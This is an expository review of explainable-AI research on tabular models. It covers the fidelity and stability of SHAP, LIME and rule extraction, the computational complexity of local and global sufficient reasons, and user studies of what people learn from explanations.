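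Local explanations don't avoid the problem, because this check is only as reliable as the importance scores. When two columns are identical, those scores depend on how SHAP fills in unknown features. If it uses matching records, X₁ and X₂ each get half the credit, because either column reveals the other. If it uses the whole dataset, X₁ correctly gets all the credit, but the model has to make predictions for combinations that never occur.

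Someone who can only run the model has to test unusual combinations of values to tell the columns apart. If altered copies draw X₁ and X₂ independently, and each is 1 half the time, the two values will differ in half of the copies. The rule is wrong about all of these, so its fidelity falls to 50% and the mistake is obvious.

The drawback is that many of the copies may make no sense. Burger altered radius and perimeter, two measurements from a breast cancer dataset that have a correlation of 0.998. When the two varied independently, 66% of the copies were unusually far from any real record, compared with 12% when the copies kept the correlation. For two weakly correlated measurements, the figure was about 7% either way.

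Keeping the correlations doesn't guarantee that a copy is possible. In a test on five features of census data, about 73% of Burger's copies broke a physical limit, whether or not they kept the correlations. Most had negative capital gains or losses. If a person has neither, random noise makes each figure negative half the time, so three copies in four have at least one impossible value. The rate depends heavily on the features. Only 0.2% of the copies were impossible in a test that used LIME's own sampling and a different set of six census features, which left out capital gains and losses. Resampling real records avoids impossible values, but it could never separate X₁ from X₂.

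Even a correct answer about the mismatched copies needs careful interpretation, because the training data contained no such cases. The model's behaviour on them may be an accident that affects none of the recorded applicants. This behaviour matters if the columns later stop matching, for example because the bank changes how it records one of them.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for rules that describe large networks pre-trained to make predictions from tables. A rule must reproduce the network's probabilities, accuracy and individual decisions on held-out data. It must also pass an intervention test, which requires access to the network's internals. This test is meant to exclude rules that match the undisturbed network but depend on a mechanism they don't include.

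### Different descriptions of the same people

Two combinations of conditions can pick out nearly the same people even if no two columns are identical. Bach (2024), in *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions*, turns the search for such combinations into an optimisation problem. Let aᵢ be 1 if instance i belongs to the original subgroup and 0 if it doesn't, and let bᵢ be the same for a candidate. With m instances, the problem is to

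maximise (1/m) Σ [aᵢ = bᵢ]

where a bracket is again 1 if true and 0 if false. The candidate must drop at least τ of the features that define the original, or all of them if there are fewer than τ. Each further alternative must differ from all the earlier ones in the same way.

Suppose 190 of the bank's applicants rent their home and have spent under two years in their job, and 170 of them belong to group A. This description and the original one disagree about 50 of the 1,000 applicants, so they are 95% similar. The model approves only 10 members of group A, so it rejects at least 160 of these 190 people. The rule "reject recent hires who rent" therefore has a precision of at least 84%, although it mentions neither income nor debt. An auditor who read only this rule would get a quite different idea of the model.

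The measure tends to be high for small subgroups because it counts everyone outside both subgroups as a match. Bach therefore also reports the Jaccard index, which divides the number of people in both subgroups by the number in at least one. In this example it is 170/220, or 77%.

Bach searched for five alternatives in each of 27 datasets, with at most three features per description. Similarity fell as τ rose. It fell most between the original and the first alternative, so several later alternatives may be about as good as the first.

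Finding the best alternative is NP-hard, but beam search, which repeatedly extends the ten best candidates so far, took between 3.5 and 8 seconds per alternative on average. A general-purpose solver with a time limit took between 166 and 869 seconds. Neither method was clearly better on the similarity measure that both maximised, although the solver did better on the Jaccard index.

Bach's subgroups describe recorded outcomes rather than a model's predictions. But the definition of an alternative depends only on who is in the subgroup, so an auditor could also apply it to a rule about a model. If quite different conditions select nearly the same people, the original rule's high precision is weak evidence that the model uses that rule's features.

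Local explanations have the same weakness. Bove and colleagues call explaining a trained model an underdetermined task, and they expect LIME and SHAP to differ even when both are faithful. A single prediction can also have many sufficient reasons, each a set of features whose values guarantee that prediction.

Fidelity may not help to choose between candidate explanations. For 250 people in census data, Burger fitted LIME's linear model to similar real records, then to the same records with feature values shuffled between them. Shuffling changed the top-ranked feature for 16% to 20% of people, but the squared disagreement with the model being explained stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Drawing a new sample of similar records changed the top feature for 8% of people, so chance probably explains some of the changes.

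### Rules that fail on new cases

A high fidelity score proves little when it is measured on the same records an analyst used to write the rules. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) points out that a decision tree can match any model perfectly on any dataset, by overfitting if necessary. A score measured on held-out records is more informative.

Obregon (2026), in *RCProb*, measured held-out fidelity on 23 datasets for four methods that extract rules from tree ensembles. The two best, RuleCOSI+ and Obregon's own RCProb, agreed with the ensemble on 91% to 92% of new cases. The worst, which used only about three rules, agreed on 73% to 76%. Good methods can therefore produce rules that mostly match the ensemble on new cases from the same source.

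Individual rules were less dependable. More than 70% of RuleCOSI+'s rules had an assigned probability of exactly 1, which implies no exceptions. Among rules that applied to fewer than ten held-out cases, the assigned probability was about 0.2 too high. Obregon compared the rules with true outcomes, so this isn't a direct measure of disagreement with the ensemble. But the error arises because a search through many candidate rules tends to keep some that were right by luck in a few records, and that would affect fidelity too. RCProb reduces the error to about 0.13 by drawing on the ensemble's probabilities, especially for rules with few records.

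A more thorough search can make overfitting worse. Bach scored subgroups on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the score dropped from training to test data by 0.122 for the solver and 0.095 for beam search. Limiting beam search to one feature cut the drop to 0.045, so shorter descriptions overfit less, although they captured less to begin with.

This problem also affects local rules, especially those that cover few records. It matters less for a list of attributions, which describes one prediction and doesn't indicate how the model will treat the next applicant. Attributions can still be unstable. LIME's, for example, can differ between two runs on the same instance.

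Extracted rules can be unstable even when their fidelity is high. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) proposes a way to measure their stability. The analyst draws many random samples from the training data, extracts rules from each, and calculates the Jaccard index of the features used by each pair of rule sets. A low average index means that another sample could easily have produced rules that use different features.

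Some methods give different explanations even without a new sample. *SIRUS* (2019) ran two established rule-learning methods, RuleFit and Node harvest, several times on the same data and got quite different lists of rules, because both start from randomly grown trees. The paper's own method returned the same six rules each time. The size of an explanation can also vary. In *CORTEX* (2025), TREPAN produced an average of 1,505 rules on one dataset, with a standard deviation of 885.

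Analysts can reduce this variation when explaining an existing model, because they can label as many invented instances as they like. *Approximation Trees* (2018) adds statistical rules for when to stop growing a surrogate tree, so that its structure reflects consistent patterns instead of sampling noise. But *On The Stability of Interpretable Models* (2018) warns that choices such as which features to include and how to generate the instances can still change the result. *Approximation Trees* also leaves open whether a model trained on a different sample would produce a different tree. A bank that retrains its model every year would therefore need to check its explanation each time, even if the new model is just as accurate.

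## Which explanations are harder to compute, and how many are valid

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved that for linear models, an explanation that must hold for every input is harder to find than one that must hold for a single input. For decision trees and neural networks, they proved that the single-input explanation is harder to find, at least when the goal is the smallest sufficient reason.

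### Local and global sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the prediction, whatever values the other features take. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its other features.

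Let f be the model, x an instance and S a set of features. Write (x_S; z) for a mixed instance that takes its values from x on the features in S and from z on all the others. Then:

- S is a local sufficient reason for x if f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every possible instance z.
- S is a global sufficient reason if it is a local sufficient reason for every possible x.

An anchor is a looser version of a local reason, because it only has to hold for 95% of altered copies.

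Suppose a simple version of the bank's model rejects applicants who have both a low income and heavy debts, and approves everyone else. The reason for a rejection must include both features. For an applicant with a high income and heavy debts, income alone is enough to explain the approval, and for one with a low income and light debts, debt alone is enough. A global reason has to work for all of these applicants, so it needs both features.

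A global reason lists a set S of features without giving their values. It partitions the inputs into subgroups, one for each combination of those values. In this example, income and debt make four subgroups. Members of a subgroup agree on every feature in S, so the model must give them the same prediction, and a correct rule for each subgroup would have a precision of 100%.

The full list of features is always a sufficient reason, so researchers look for short ones. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. It is smallest if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. Suppose a model approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both savings and a steady job. For an applicant with all three, {savings, steady job} is minimal but not smallest, because {guarantor} is also sufficient and has only one feature.

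### One global reason, but many local ones

Every model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason. Suppose S₁ and S₂ are both global sufficient reasons, and x and y are any two instances that agree on the features the two sets share. Because of that agreement, there is an instance w that matches x on S₁ and y on S₂. The model must give w the same prediction as x, since they agree on S₁, and the same prediction as y, since they agree on S₂. So x and y get the same prediction, which means the shared features are sufficient by themselves. Two different minimal reasons therefore can't exist, because their overlap would be a smaller sufficient reason than either.

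Bassan, Amir and Katz also show that this set contains exactly the features that can change some prediction on their own, so it can be large. If changing an applicant's postcode alone would change the decision in even one possible case, the set must include the postcode.

Uniqueness also depends on including instances that never occur. In the earlier example of two columns that always match, either column alone determines the prediction for every real applicant, so {X₁} and {X₂} are both sufficient and share no features. The proof fails in this case because w would have to be an applicant whose columns differ, and no such applicant exists.

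There can be far more local reasons. Suppose a model approves anyone who meets at least 5 of 10 criteria. For an applicant who meets all 10, any set of 5 criteria guarantees approval and no set of 4 does, so there are 252 smallest sufficient reasons. With 50 criteria and a threshold of 25, there are about 126 trillion. Bassan, Amir and Katz use this type of model to prove that the number can grow roughly as 2ⁿ/√n, where n is the number of features.

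The number of valid explanations matters to the person who gets one. An applicant who meets none of the 10 criteria has 210 smallest reasons for rejection, because failing any 6 criteria guarantees it. The bank could truthfully give any one of these reasons, leaving out whichever four criteria it would rather not discuss.

### Building the global reason from local changes

A contrastive reason for an instance is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter its prediction, much like a counterfactual explanation. Every global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason of every instance. Otherwise, we could hold the global reason fixed, change only the contrastive features, and get a different prediction. The smallest global sufficient reason is therefore the smallest set that shares a feature with every local contrastive reason. Finding it is closely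 related to the set-cover problem involved in finding consistent rules.

Bassan, Amir and Katz illustrate this with the contrastive reasons {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. No feature appears in all three, so the global reason needs at least two features. Feature 2 is in the first two sets and feature 4 is in the last two, so {2, 4} is enough.

The example shows what it means to meet every set, but no model could have exactly this list, because {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} would work equally well, which contradicts uniqueness. A complete list always includes some single features. If changing features 1 and 2 together flips a prediction, then changing them one at a time must flip it at one of the two steps. The feature changed at that step is a contrastive reason by itself, either for the original instance or for the instance with only the first change made. If the list also contained {2} and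 {4}, then {2, 4} would be the only smallest answer.

### How hard each reason is to find

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input. Four classes matter here:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, for example in time proportional to the square or cube of the input's size.
- NP contains the problems where a program can quickly confirm a "yes" if someone supplies the solution, as with a completed sudoku.
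- coNP contains the problems where a program can quickly confirm a "no" if someone supplies a counterexample.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains harder problems, where a "yes" requires a solution that has no counterexample, so even checking a proposed solution can be a coNP task.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The table combines the local results of Barceló and colleagues with the global results of Bassan, Amir and Katz. "Find" here means deciding whether there is a reason with at most a given number of features.

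| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a proposed local reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Check a proposed global reason | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest local reason | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find the smallest global reason | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |

These labels describe the worst case, and a particular bank's model may be much easier. They also don't mean that the hard tasks need exponential time. Many computer scientists assume this for a standard logic problem called satisfiability, which is known as the exponential time hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) claims to refute it. Unless P equals NP, which nobody has shown, none of the hard tasks in the table has a polynomial-time method.

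For a linear model, a program can find the smallest local reason for a prediction just by sorting the features. Suppose a bank gives 6 points for a steady job, 4 for owning a home, 2 for savings and 1 for being an existing customer, and approves anyone with at least 6 points. One applicant has everything except the steady job. The program fixes the applicant's most valuable features first and assumes the worst about the rest. Owning a home guarantees 4 points, and savings bring the guaranteed total to 6, so {home, savings} is enough for approval.

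To find the global reason, the bank must check whether each criterion could ever change a decision. Being an existing customer is worth one point, so it matters only if the other criteria can add up to exactly 5. They can't, because they are worth 6, 4 and 2 points, which are all even. The global reason therefore consists of those three criteria. This is easy to check with four criteria, but with 50 there are 2⁴⁹ combinations of the others. Deciding whether some of a set of numbers add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

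This is less of an obstacle for an ordinary scorecard, because subset-sum is hard only when the numbers are very large or very precise. If the points are whole numbers that add up to a few thousand, a program can list every total the criteria can reach.

In a decision tree, the path that an instance follows is always a sufficient reason for the prediction, but it may include unnecessary features. If the bank's tree tests income and then debt, the path for someone with a low income and light debts includes both features, although debt alone is enough to determine the prediction. A program can quickly check whether any one set of features is sufficient, but the number of sets doubles with each extra feature.

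The global task doesn't need this search. A set of features S fails only if two instances that agree on S can reach leaves with different predictions, so a program can test S by comparing pairs of leaves. A tree with 100 leaves has 4,950 pairs. The program starts with all the features and tries to drop each one once. There is only one minimal global reason, so the order doesn't matter and the remaining features are also the smallest reason.

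For neural networks, the global task is easier than the local one but still hard. It needs about one call per feature to a verifier, a program that either proves a statement about a network or finds a counterexample, and each call may be slow. Bassan, Amir and Katz write that finding the smallest local reason needs exponentially many calls. The completeness result supports a weaker claim, that no method can always find it with polynomially many calls unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are the same.

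The gap is also much narrower for applicants who will accept a minimal reason instead of the smallest one. The same procedure, which tries to drop each feature once, finds a minimal local reason with the same number of checks. It is fast for trees, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes using it with neural network verifiers, where the features outside the reason may vary only within a set distance of their original values. Local explanations are harder here mainly because finding the smallest reason means comparing so many minimal ones.

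### Allowing exceptions

A reason that holds without exception may have to include nearly every feature, so researchers also study a probabilistic version. This version, Koriche and Bounia's global relevance, is how often two instances that agree on a set of features K get the same prediction.

If the model rejects a share p of a subgroup, two random members get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Global relevance is the average of this probability over the subgroups, weighted by size. The simple loan model rejects an applicant if x₁ (low income) and x₂ (heavy debts) are both true. Suppose each is true half the time, independently of the other.

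| Features in K | Share rejected in each subgroup | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625 |
| x₁ | 0% if x₁ is false, 50% if it is true | (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0% in three subgroups, 100% in one | 1 |

Adding a feature to K never lowers global relevance, because splitting a subgroup can't make its parts less uniform on average. But it can lower local relevance. For example, 75% of all applicants get the same decision as an approved applicant with a low income and light debts, but only 50% of applicants with low incomes do.

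Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show how this difference affects computation. A program can start with all the features and drop them one at a time, as long as relevance stays above a threshold. For global relevance, once the program can't drop any single feature, it can't drop a larger group either, so the remaining set is minimal.

For local relevance, the program can keep features that the explanation doesn't need. Suppose two features each take ten equally likely values, and the model approves everyone except people who have the value 1 on exactly one of them. For an applicant with the value 1 on both, fixing both features gives a local relevance of 100%, fixing either one gives 10%, and fixing neither gives 82%. With a threshold of 80%, the program can't drop either feature alone, so it returns both, although fixing neither would meet the threshold.

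Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that finding a minimal global set takes polynomial time for any model that predicts in polynomial time, if relevance is measured on a fixed dataset. The algorithm runs the model on every record, groups the records by K and counts. The corresponding local problem is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

Measuring relevance on a dataset gives income alone a perfect score of 1 if no two applicants in the records have exactly the same income, because every subgroup then contains only one person. The features need to be grouped into broad ranges before the result means much.

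Finding the smallest global set is harder than finding a minimal one. Bassan, Huang and Katz analyse a greedy method that starts with no features and repeatedly adds whichever feature raises relevance most. They prove that, for a fixed dataset, the set it finds is within a constant factor of the smallest possible size, while no such guarantee is possible for the local problem unless P equals NP.

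But the proof assumes that the features are independent, and in a finite dataset this requires every combination of values to occur. A dataset with twenty yes-or-no features would need over a million records. The guarantee therefore covers few real datasets, though the greedy method may still work well without it.

Allowing exceptions also means that a model can have more than one minimal global explanation. Suppose a model predicts the majority value of three independent features, each equally likely to be yes or no. Any one feature has a relevance of 0.625, and any two have 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, all three pairs are minimal global explanations, and each divides the applicants differently. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that the number of such explanations can grow exponentially, as the number of local reasons can. An auditor can therefore get different but equally valid lists of important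 features from the same model.

### Finding the best few features with black-box access

Koriche and Bounia fix the number of features instead of the relevance. The user chooses a limit k, and their method looks for the set of at most k features with the highest global relevance. The method can run the model on any input but can't see the model's internals. They object to relying on a fixed dataset because, with many features, the records cover a negligible fraction of the possible inputs. A greedy search can miss features that matter only in combination.

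Their method writes the two predictions as −1 and +1 and splits the model into components, each tied to a particular set of features. The squares of the components' sizes add up to 1. If W is the total for all components whose features lie inside K, then

relevance(K) = (1 + W) / 2

In the simple loan model, there are four components, for no features, x₁, x₂ and the pair. Each has a square of 0.25. For K = {x₁}, W is 0.25 + 0.25, which gives a relevance of 0.75, as before. The method works as follows:

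1. Estimate the total weight of whole families of components by running the model on random inputs. Discard families with little weight and subdivide the rest until only the large components are left.
2. Discard features that contribute little to these components.
3. Try every set of up to k remaining features, and return the one with the highest estimated relevance.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the relevance of the result is within ε of the best that any k features can reach. The running time is polynomial in the total number of features, in ln(1/δ) and in (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take. It therefore grows much faster with the number of features in the explanation than with the number of columns in the table. With yes-or-no features, raising k by one roughly quadruples the number of times the method runs the model.

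Koriche and Bounia tested the new method on an artificial model designed to defeat greedy search. One feature helped by itself, while the others helped only when all of them were known. In 28 of the 30 runs with at least three features to find, greedy search picked the feature that helped by itself and then stopped. The new method found the full set in all 40 of its runs.

They also explained neural networks trained on nine real datasets, with 8 to 20 features converted to yes-or-no tests. They ran each method six times for every k from 1 to 5.

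| Result | New method | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found a best possible set | 246 of 270 | 211 of 270 |
| Largest shortfall in relevance | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Cases where all six runs gave the same set | 45 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Time for five features | 4 to 41 minutes | Less than a second |

On these data, the greedy search's explanations were only slightly less relevant than the new method's, and it took a tiny fraction of the time. Stability is a better reason to use the new method, since a bank that reran the greedy search could name different features.

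The measured shortfalls are also better evidence than the guarantee. The tests set ε at 0.35. On one set of credit records, the best five features had a relevance of 0.783, so the guarantee only required a relevance of at least 0.433. Any five features would meet that, because relevance is never below 0.5 when there are two possible predictions.

A more serious limitation is that both the method and the "best possible" sets assume that features vary independently. On criminal risk scores, the best three tests were whether a person was over 31, whether they had more than two prior offences, and whether they were under 25. Nobody is both over 31 and under 25, so two of the eight subgroups are impossible. They still count towards relevance, so a different set of tests might be best for real people. Koriche and Bounia acknowledge that their assumption leaves out the complex dependencies in real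 data.

### From a set of features to a description of subgroups

A set of features doesn't describe what the model does in each subgroup. If the bank's model swapped every approval and rejection, every set would keep the same relevance. Global reasons are easier to compute than local ones, but they are also less informative, because a local reason comes with one person's values and prediction, while a global reason gives neither.

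For the credit records, the best three features were whether the applicant had no checking account, whether the loan was longer than 18 months, and whether savings were below 100. Two random members of the same subgroup got different predictions 24.7% of the time. An auditor could run the model on members of all eight subgroups and write a rule for each that predicts its more common decision.

The relevance gives a range for the fidelity of those rules. If a share m of a subgroup gets the less common decision, two random members disagree with probability 2m(1 − m), which is between m and 2m. The rules would therefore be wrong for 12.4% to 24.7% of applicants, still assuming independent features.

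Eight rules are manageable, but the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the size of K. With five features of ten values each, a table of 1,000 applicants would leave at least 99% of the 100,000 subgroups empty. A readable summary has to merge subgroups that the model treats alike. The simple loan model has four subgroups but can be summarised in two lines: reject people with low incomes and heavy debts, and approve everyone else. Choosing those lines is a separate optimisation problem, which BETA and MUSE solve only approximately.

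## What people can work out from each kind of explanation

Researchers also test explanations on people. They usually give participants an explanation and a task, and the results depend heavily on which task they choose. Four kinds are common:

- predicting the model's output for a given case, such as one loan applicant
- stating how the model treats a kind of case, such as people with low incomes and heavy debts
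- finding a fault, such as a feature that the model shouldn't use
- deciding whether to rely on the model's advice

Someone can know how a model treats a group and still be bad at predicting its individual decisions. A loan officer who has memorised the rule for group A can describe how the model treats that group, but will predict the wrong decision for its 10 approved members. Researchers call predicting a model's decisions forward simulation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats it as a minimal requirement for understanding a model, but warns that people who do it well don't necessarily perform well when working with AI.

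### Questions about a kind of case

Lakkaraju and Caruana asked 33 people five questions about the neural network that labelled patients as depressed or healthy. Each person answered using a rule summary of the network in one of three formats. One question was whether they could be certain that the network would label a 65-year-old woman healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true of her. In a follow-up, 11 people answered the same questions using BETA rules whose outer conditions matched the features in each question, such as smoking and exercise for a question about a smoker who doesn't exercise.

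| Format | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| BETA's two-level rules | 94.5% | 160.1 seconds |
| Decision set | 89.2% | 231.1 seconds |
| Decision list | 83.7% | 368.5 seconds |
| Two-level rules suited to the question (follow-up) | 98.3% | 78.3 seconds |

These samples are very small. If the 33 people were split evenly, each format got 55 answers, of which about 52, 49 and 46 were correct. The six-answer difference between the best and worst formats could easily be chance. The differences in time are more convincing, since people have to read a decision list from the top. The researchers picked the suitable rules for the follow-up, so those times don't include the time a real user would need to work out which features to ask for.

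Participants also had to work out what followed from the summary rather than what the network did, so they could score 100% even if the summary was wrong about the network. In Gajcin and colleagues' study, participants had to use the screening model's rules to predict what the model itself would do, and they were right only 60% of the time.

The results of the BETA study are a reason to prefer two-level rules to decision lists, but they can't show that either is better than LIME, because no participant saw a local explanation.

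### Predicting the output for one case

A local explanation can reveal the answer if participants see it for the case they are predicting. In the loan example, someone who knows that the average score is 73.5% and sees Shapley values of −40.1 and −28.4 can add the three numbers to get the model's score of 5%, without understanding anything about the model. A global explanation is the same for every case, as *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out, so it helps only if the participant can apply it.

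*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) reports the most favourable result for local explanations. In its study, 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners predicted whether an image classifier would label each of 40 pictures a zebra. The explanations scored concepts such as "striped" by how much they contributed to that label. People who saw no explanation were right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw global scores for the whole zebra class and 82% for those who saw both the global scores and local scores for each picture.

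The experiment had no group with local scores only, so it can't show whether the global scores contributed to the 82%. Some participants said they used the global scores to decide how much weight to give each local one. But some of the gain may come from participants reading the answer directly from the local scores. In one published example, the classifier did not predict "zebra" and every local score was zero. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that the task was inherently local and that many of the pictures were edge cases, which put the global explanation at a disadvantage.

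### Global, subgroup and local formulas for house prices

*Incremental XAI* comes closest to a direct comparison of global, subgroup and local explanations. Its 160 participants tried to predict the prices that a random forest would give to houses. Every explanation was a formula that multiplied four features (bathrooms, living area, grade and age) by fixed amounts and added up the results. There were four formats:

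- one global formula for all houses
- two separate formulas, for houses below and above 2,500 square feet
- the same two groups, but with the large-house formula written as changes to the small-house one, such as $95,000 per thousand square feet plus another $120,000 for large houses
- a LIME formula for each house

Each participant used one format for 30 houses. They estimated each price first without the explanation and then with the explanation and its estimate in view, before seeing the model's actual price. At the end, they tried to recall the numbers in the formulas. The table gives average errors and times, pooled as in the published comparisons, with "Subgroup" covering both two-group formats.

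| Task | Better formats | Worse formats |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's price, explanation in view | Subgroup and local: $66,000 | Global: $145,100 |
| Predict the model's price, explanation hidden | Subgroup and local: $172,600 | Global: $270,100 |
| Predict the explanation's own estimate, explanation hidden | Subgroup: $134,200 | Global and local: $231,600 |
| Time to answer, explanation hidden | Global and "changes" format: 46.8 seconds | Separate formulas and local: 55.7 seconds |

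Local explanations worked about as well as the subgroup formats while people could see the explanations. Once the explanations were hidden, errors for large houses were about $105,000 smaller with the subgroup formats. This makes sense, because someone who has seen a different formula for every house has no obvious formula to apply to the next one. LIME isn't designed to teach general lessons, as the paper acknowledges, but people often use it that way.

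The results with the explanation in view are harder to interpret, because participants could copy its estimate. Copying the global formula would have given an average error of roughly $81,000, judging by its usual errors on small and large houses, which each made up half of the test. People who saw that formula were off by $145,100, much worse than if they had copied it. Perhaps they had learned from the feedback that the formula was unreliable and then overcorrected. For the other three formats, copying would have given an average error of about $54,000, not far from the $66,000 that people achieved. The advantage of those formats in this test may therefore reflect the accuracy of the formulas more than what people understood.

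The experiment can't settle the paper's criticism that MUSE may use different features in each subgroup, because both subgroup formats used the same four features throughout. Writing the second formula as changes to the first made people faster, but it didn't significantly improve their predictions or recall. Across all the formats, recall differed significantly only for the constant in the formula, which people remembered better with the "changes" format than with the global or local one.

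The study also had no group without an explanation. Participants saw the model's actual price after every house, so some of what they learned could have come from that feedback alone.

### When explanations made no difference

In several experiments, explanations didn't help people predict a model's output. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) tested whether people learn more when similar cases share an explanation. Its 207 participants guessed a model's predictions about 40 people's incomes and saw a counterfactual after each guess. One group saw a separate counterfactual for each person. Another saw counterfactuals, such as working 50 hours a week and having a bachelor's degree, that each applied to five similar people. A third group saw these shared counterfactuals with a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics.

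Without explanations, the three groups were right about 40 new people 81.6%, 83.9% and 83.2% of the time, with no significant overall difference. A separate test found a rising trend in accuracy from individual counterfactuals to shared ones, and then to shared ones with the hint, but the averages don't follow that order. Participants were already about 80% accurate during training, which left little room to improve.

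*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used a task that people find much harder. The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to distinguish fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Participants guessed the model's answer for each review, then tried to change that answer by editing the review, without altering what the review said about the guest's stay. They saw the model's response to every edit. After every two reviews with explanations, they did one without.

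Two of the explanations, LIME and integrated gradients, were local. Integrated gradients scores words by adding up how sensitive the model is to them along a path from a blank input to the actual text. The global explanations came from a linear surrogate that agreed with BERT on 88.2% of reviews. One version highlighted words in each review according to the surrogate's fixed weights. The other also listed the 20 words most strongly associated with each answer. About 25 people used each format.

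| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Answers changed by editing, without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from the global surrogate | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| The same highlights and the word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations significantly improved the guesses. This is a fairly strong null result, because participants could also experiment freely with the model for up to three minutes per review. Arora and colleagues also found no significant improvement when the true weights of a simple linear model were highlighted, so the failure wasn't due to an unfaithful explanation.

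### Changing an answer and finding a fault

The same people did benefit from the word lists when they edited reviews. They changed the model's answer in 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people without explanations. Neither local method produced a significant improvement in the test. Integrated gradients had helped only during training, when people could see the highlights.

Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few words that influence the model without learning how it combines all the words in a review. They could then push its answer in one direction but not predict it from scratch. This is a plausible reason why an explanation can help people edit but not predict. However, the people with word lists also had highlights, so they had more information than the LIME group, and only about one in five edits used a listed word.

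Editing is related to finding faults, since a model that changes its answer because of an irrelevant word is faulty. Armgaan and colleagues give a more direct example. They used their own global rules to diagnose a graph neural network that classified users in a network as active or inactive. In the data, inactive users mostly had active neighbours, but the rule for inactive users described inactive neighbours. The researchers looked at individual cases and found that the model had wrongly labelled those neighbours as inactive too. About a third of the users it called inactive were really active.

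The people who found this fault suspected it from the global rule and confirmed it with individual cases, which seems a sensible way to use both. But this was one fault, and they had built the method and knew the data. Local explanations have also exposed faults, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup test. Neither study shows which kind of explanation helps people find more faults.

Anticipating a model's mistakes seems harder. In the zebra study, the classifier got 11 of the pictures wrong, judging by what most participants saw in them. Local and global scores together raised correct predictions on these from 68% to 74%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

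### Deciding whether to rely on the model

Explanations can make people more willing to accept a model's advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 people. Those who saw an explanation for each recommendation were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong. Lakkaraju and Bastani found a similar risk with global rules that closely matched a model's predictions but were misleading.

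Studies disagree about whether adding a global explanation to local ones helps. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), some found that it improved understanding and reduced excessive trust, while others found that it only added work. The favourable studies tended to involve predictions from data, such as the risk of reoffending, where people couldn't easily check the answer, while the unfavourable ones tended to involve text that people could read for themselves. A reasonable hypothesis is that global explanations help when people can't easily check the answer, but the studies differed in other ways too.

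*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) showed people global and local explanations at once. They put more trust in the model that was objectively more certain, and based their choices on the local and global images about equally often. Because the same people saw both, the result doesn't show the effect of each kind separately.

### Feeling that one understands

People often draw conclusions that a local explanation can't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One explanation was a set of curves showing how a single applicant's score would change as each feature varied. All nine assumed the same trends would hold for other applicants.

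Seeing more explanations didn't reliably correct such mistakes. When participants saw three local explanations side by side, some treated apparent agreement between them as proof that they had read the first one correctly. One person who later saw the global importance of each feature couldn't understand why it differed from the local ranking.

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online with either the curves or local attributions. Four of the ten questions could be answered from the explanation. For the other six, two of which asked about applicants in general, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had only the explanation recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable questions with attributions and 16.4% with the curves. Those with attributions answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly, so an ordinary comprehension test with only answerable questions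 would have made their understanding look much better than it was.

Other participants first practised with a chatbot that told them when a question went beyond the explanation. They recognised 49.7% of such questions with attributions and 34.3% with the curves. When the chatbot also supplied an explanation that answered the question, the figures rose to 65.7% and 60.6%. A bank that sends out local explanations should therefore probably say what they leave out and where to find it.

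Ratings are a poor substitute for testing what people can work out from an explanation. In *Incremental XAI*, people found all four formats about equally helpful, although those given the global formula made much larger errors. Experts interviewed for *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data-protection law, rated how well they understood a single decision. Some found global SHAP values completely unhelpful, and most found local ones helpful to some degree. Opinions of LORE's rules ranged from not at all helpful to very helpful. In a loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants called rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, while 12 said the explanations were hard to understand and didn't give the reasoning behind the rules.

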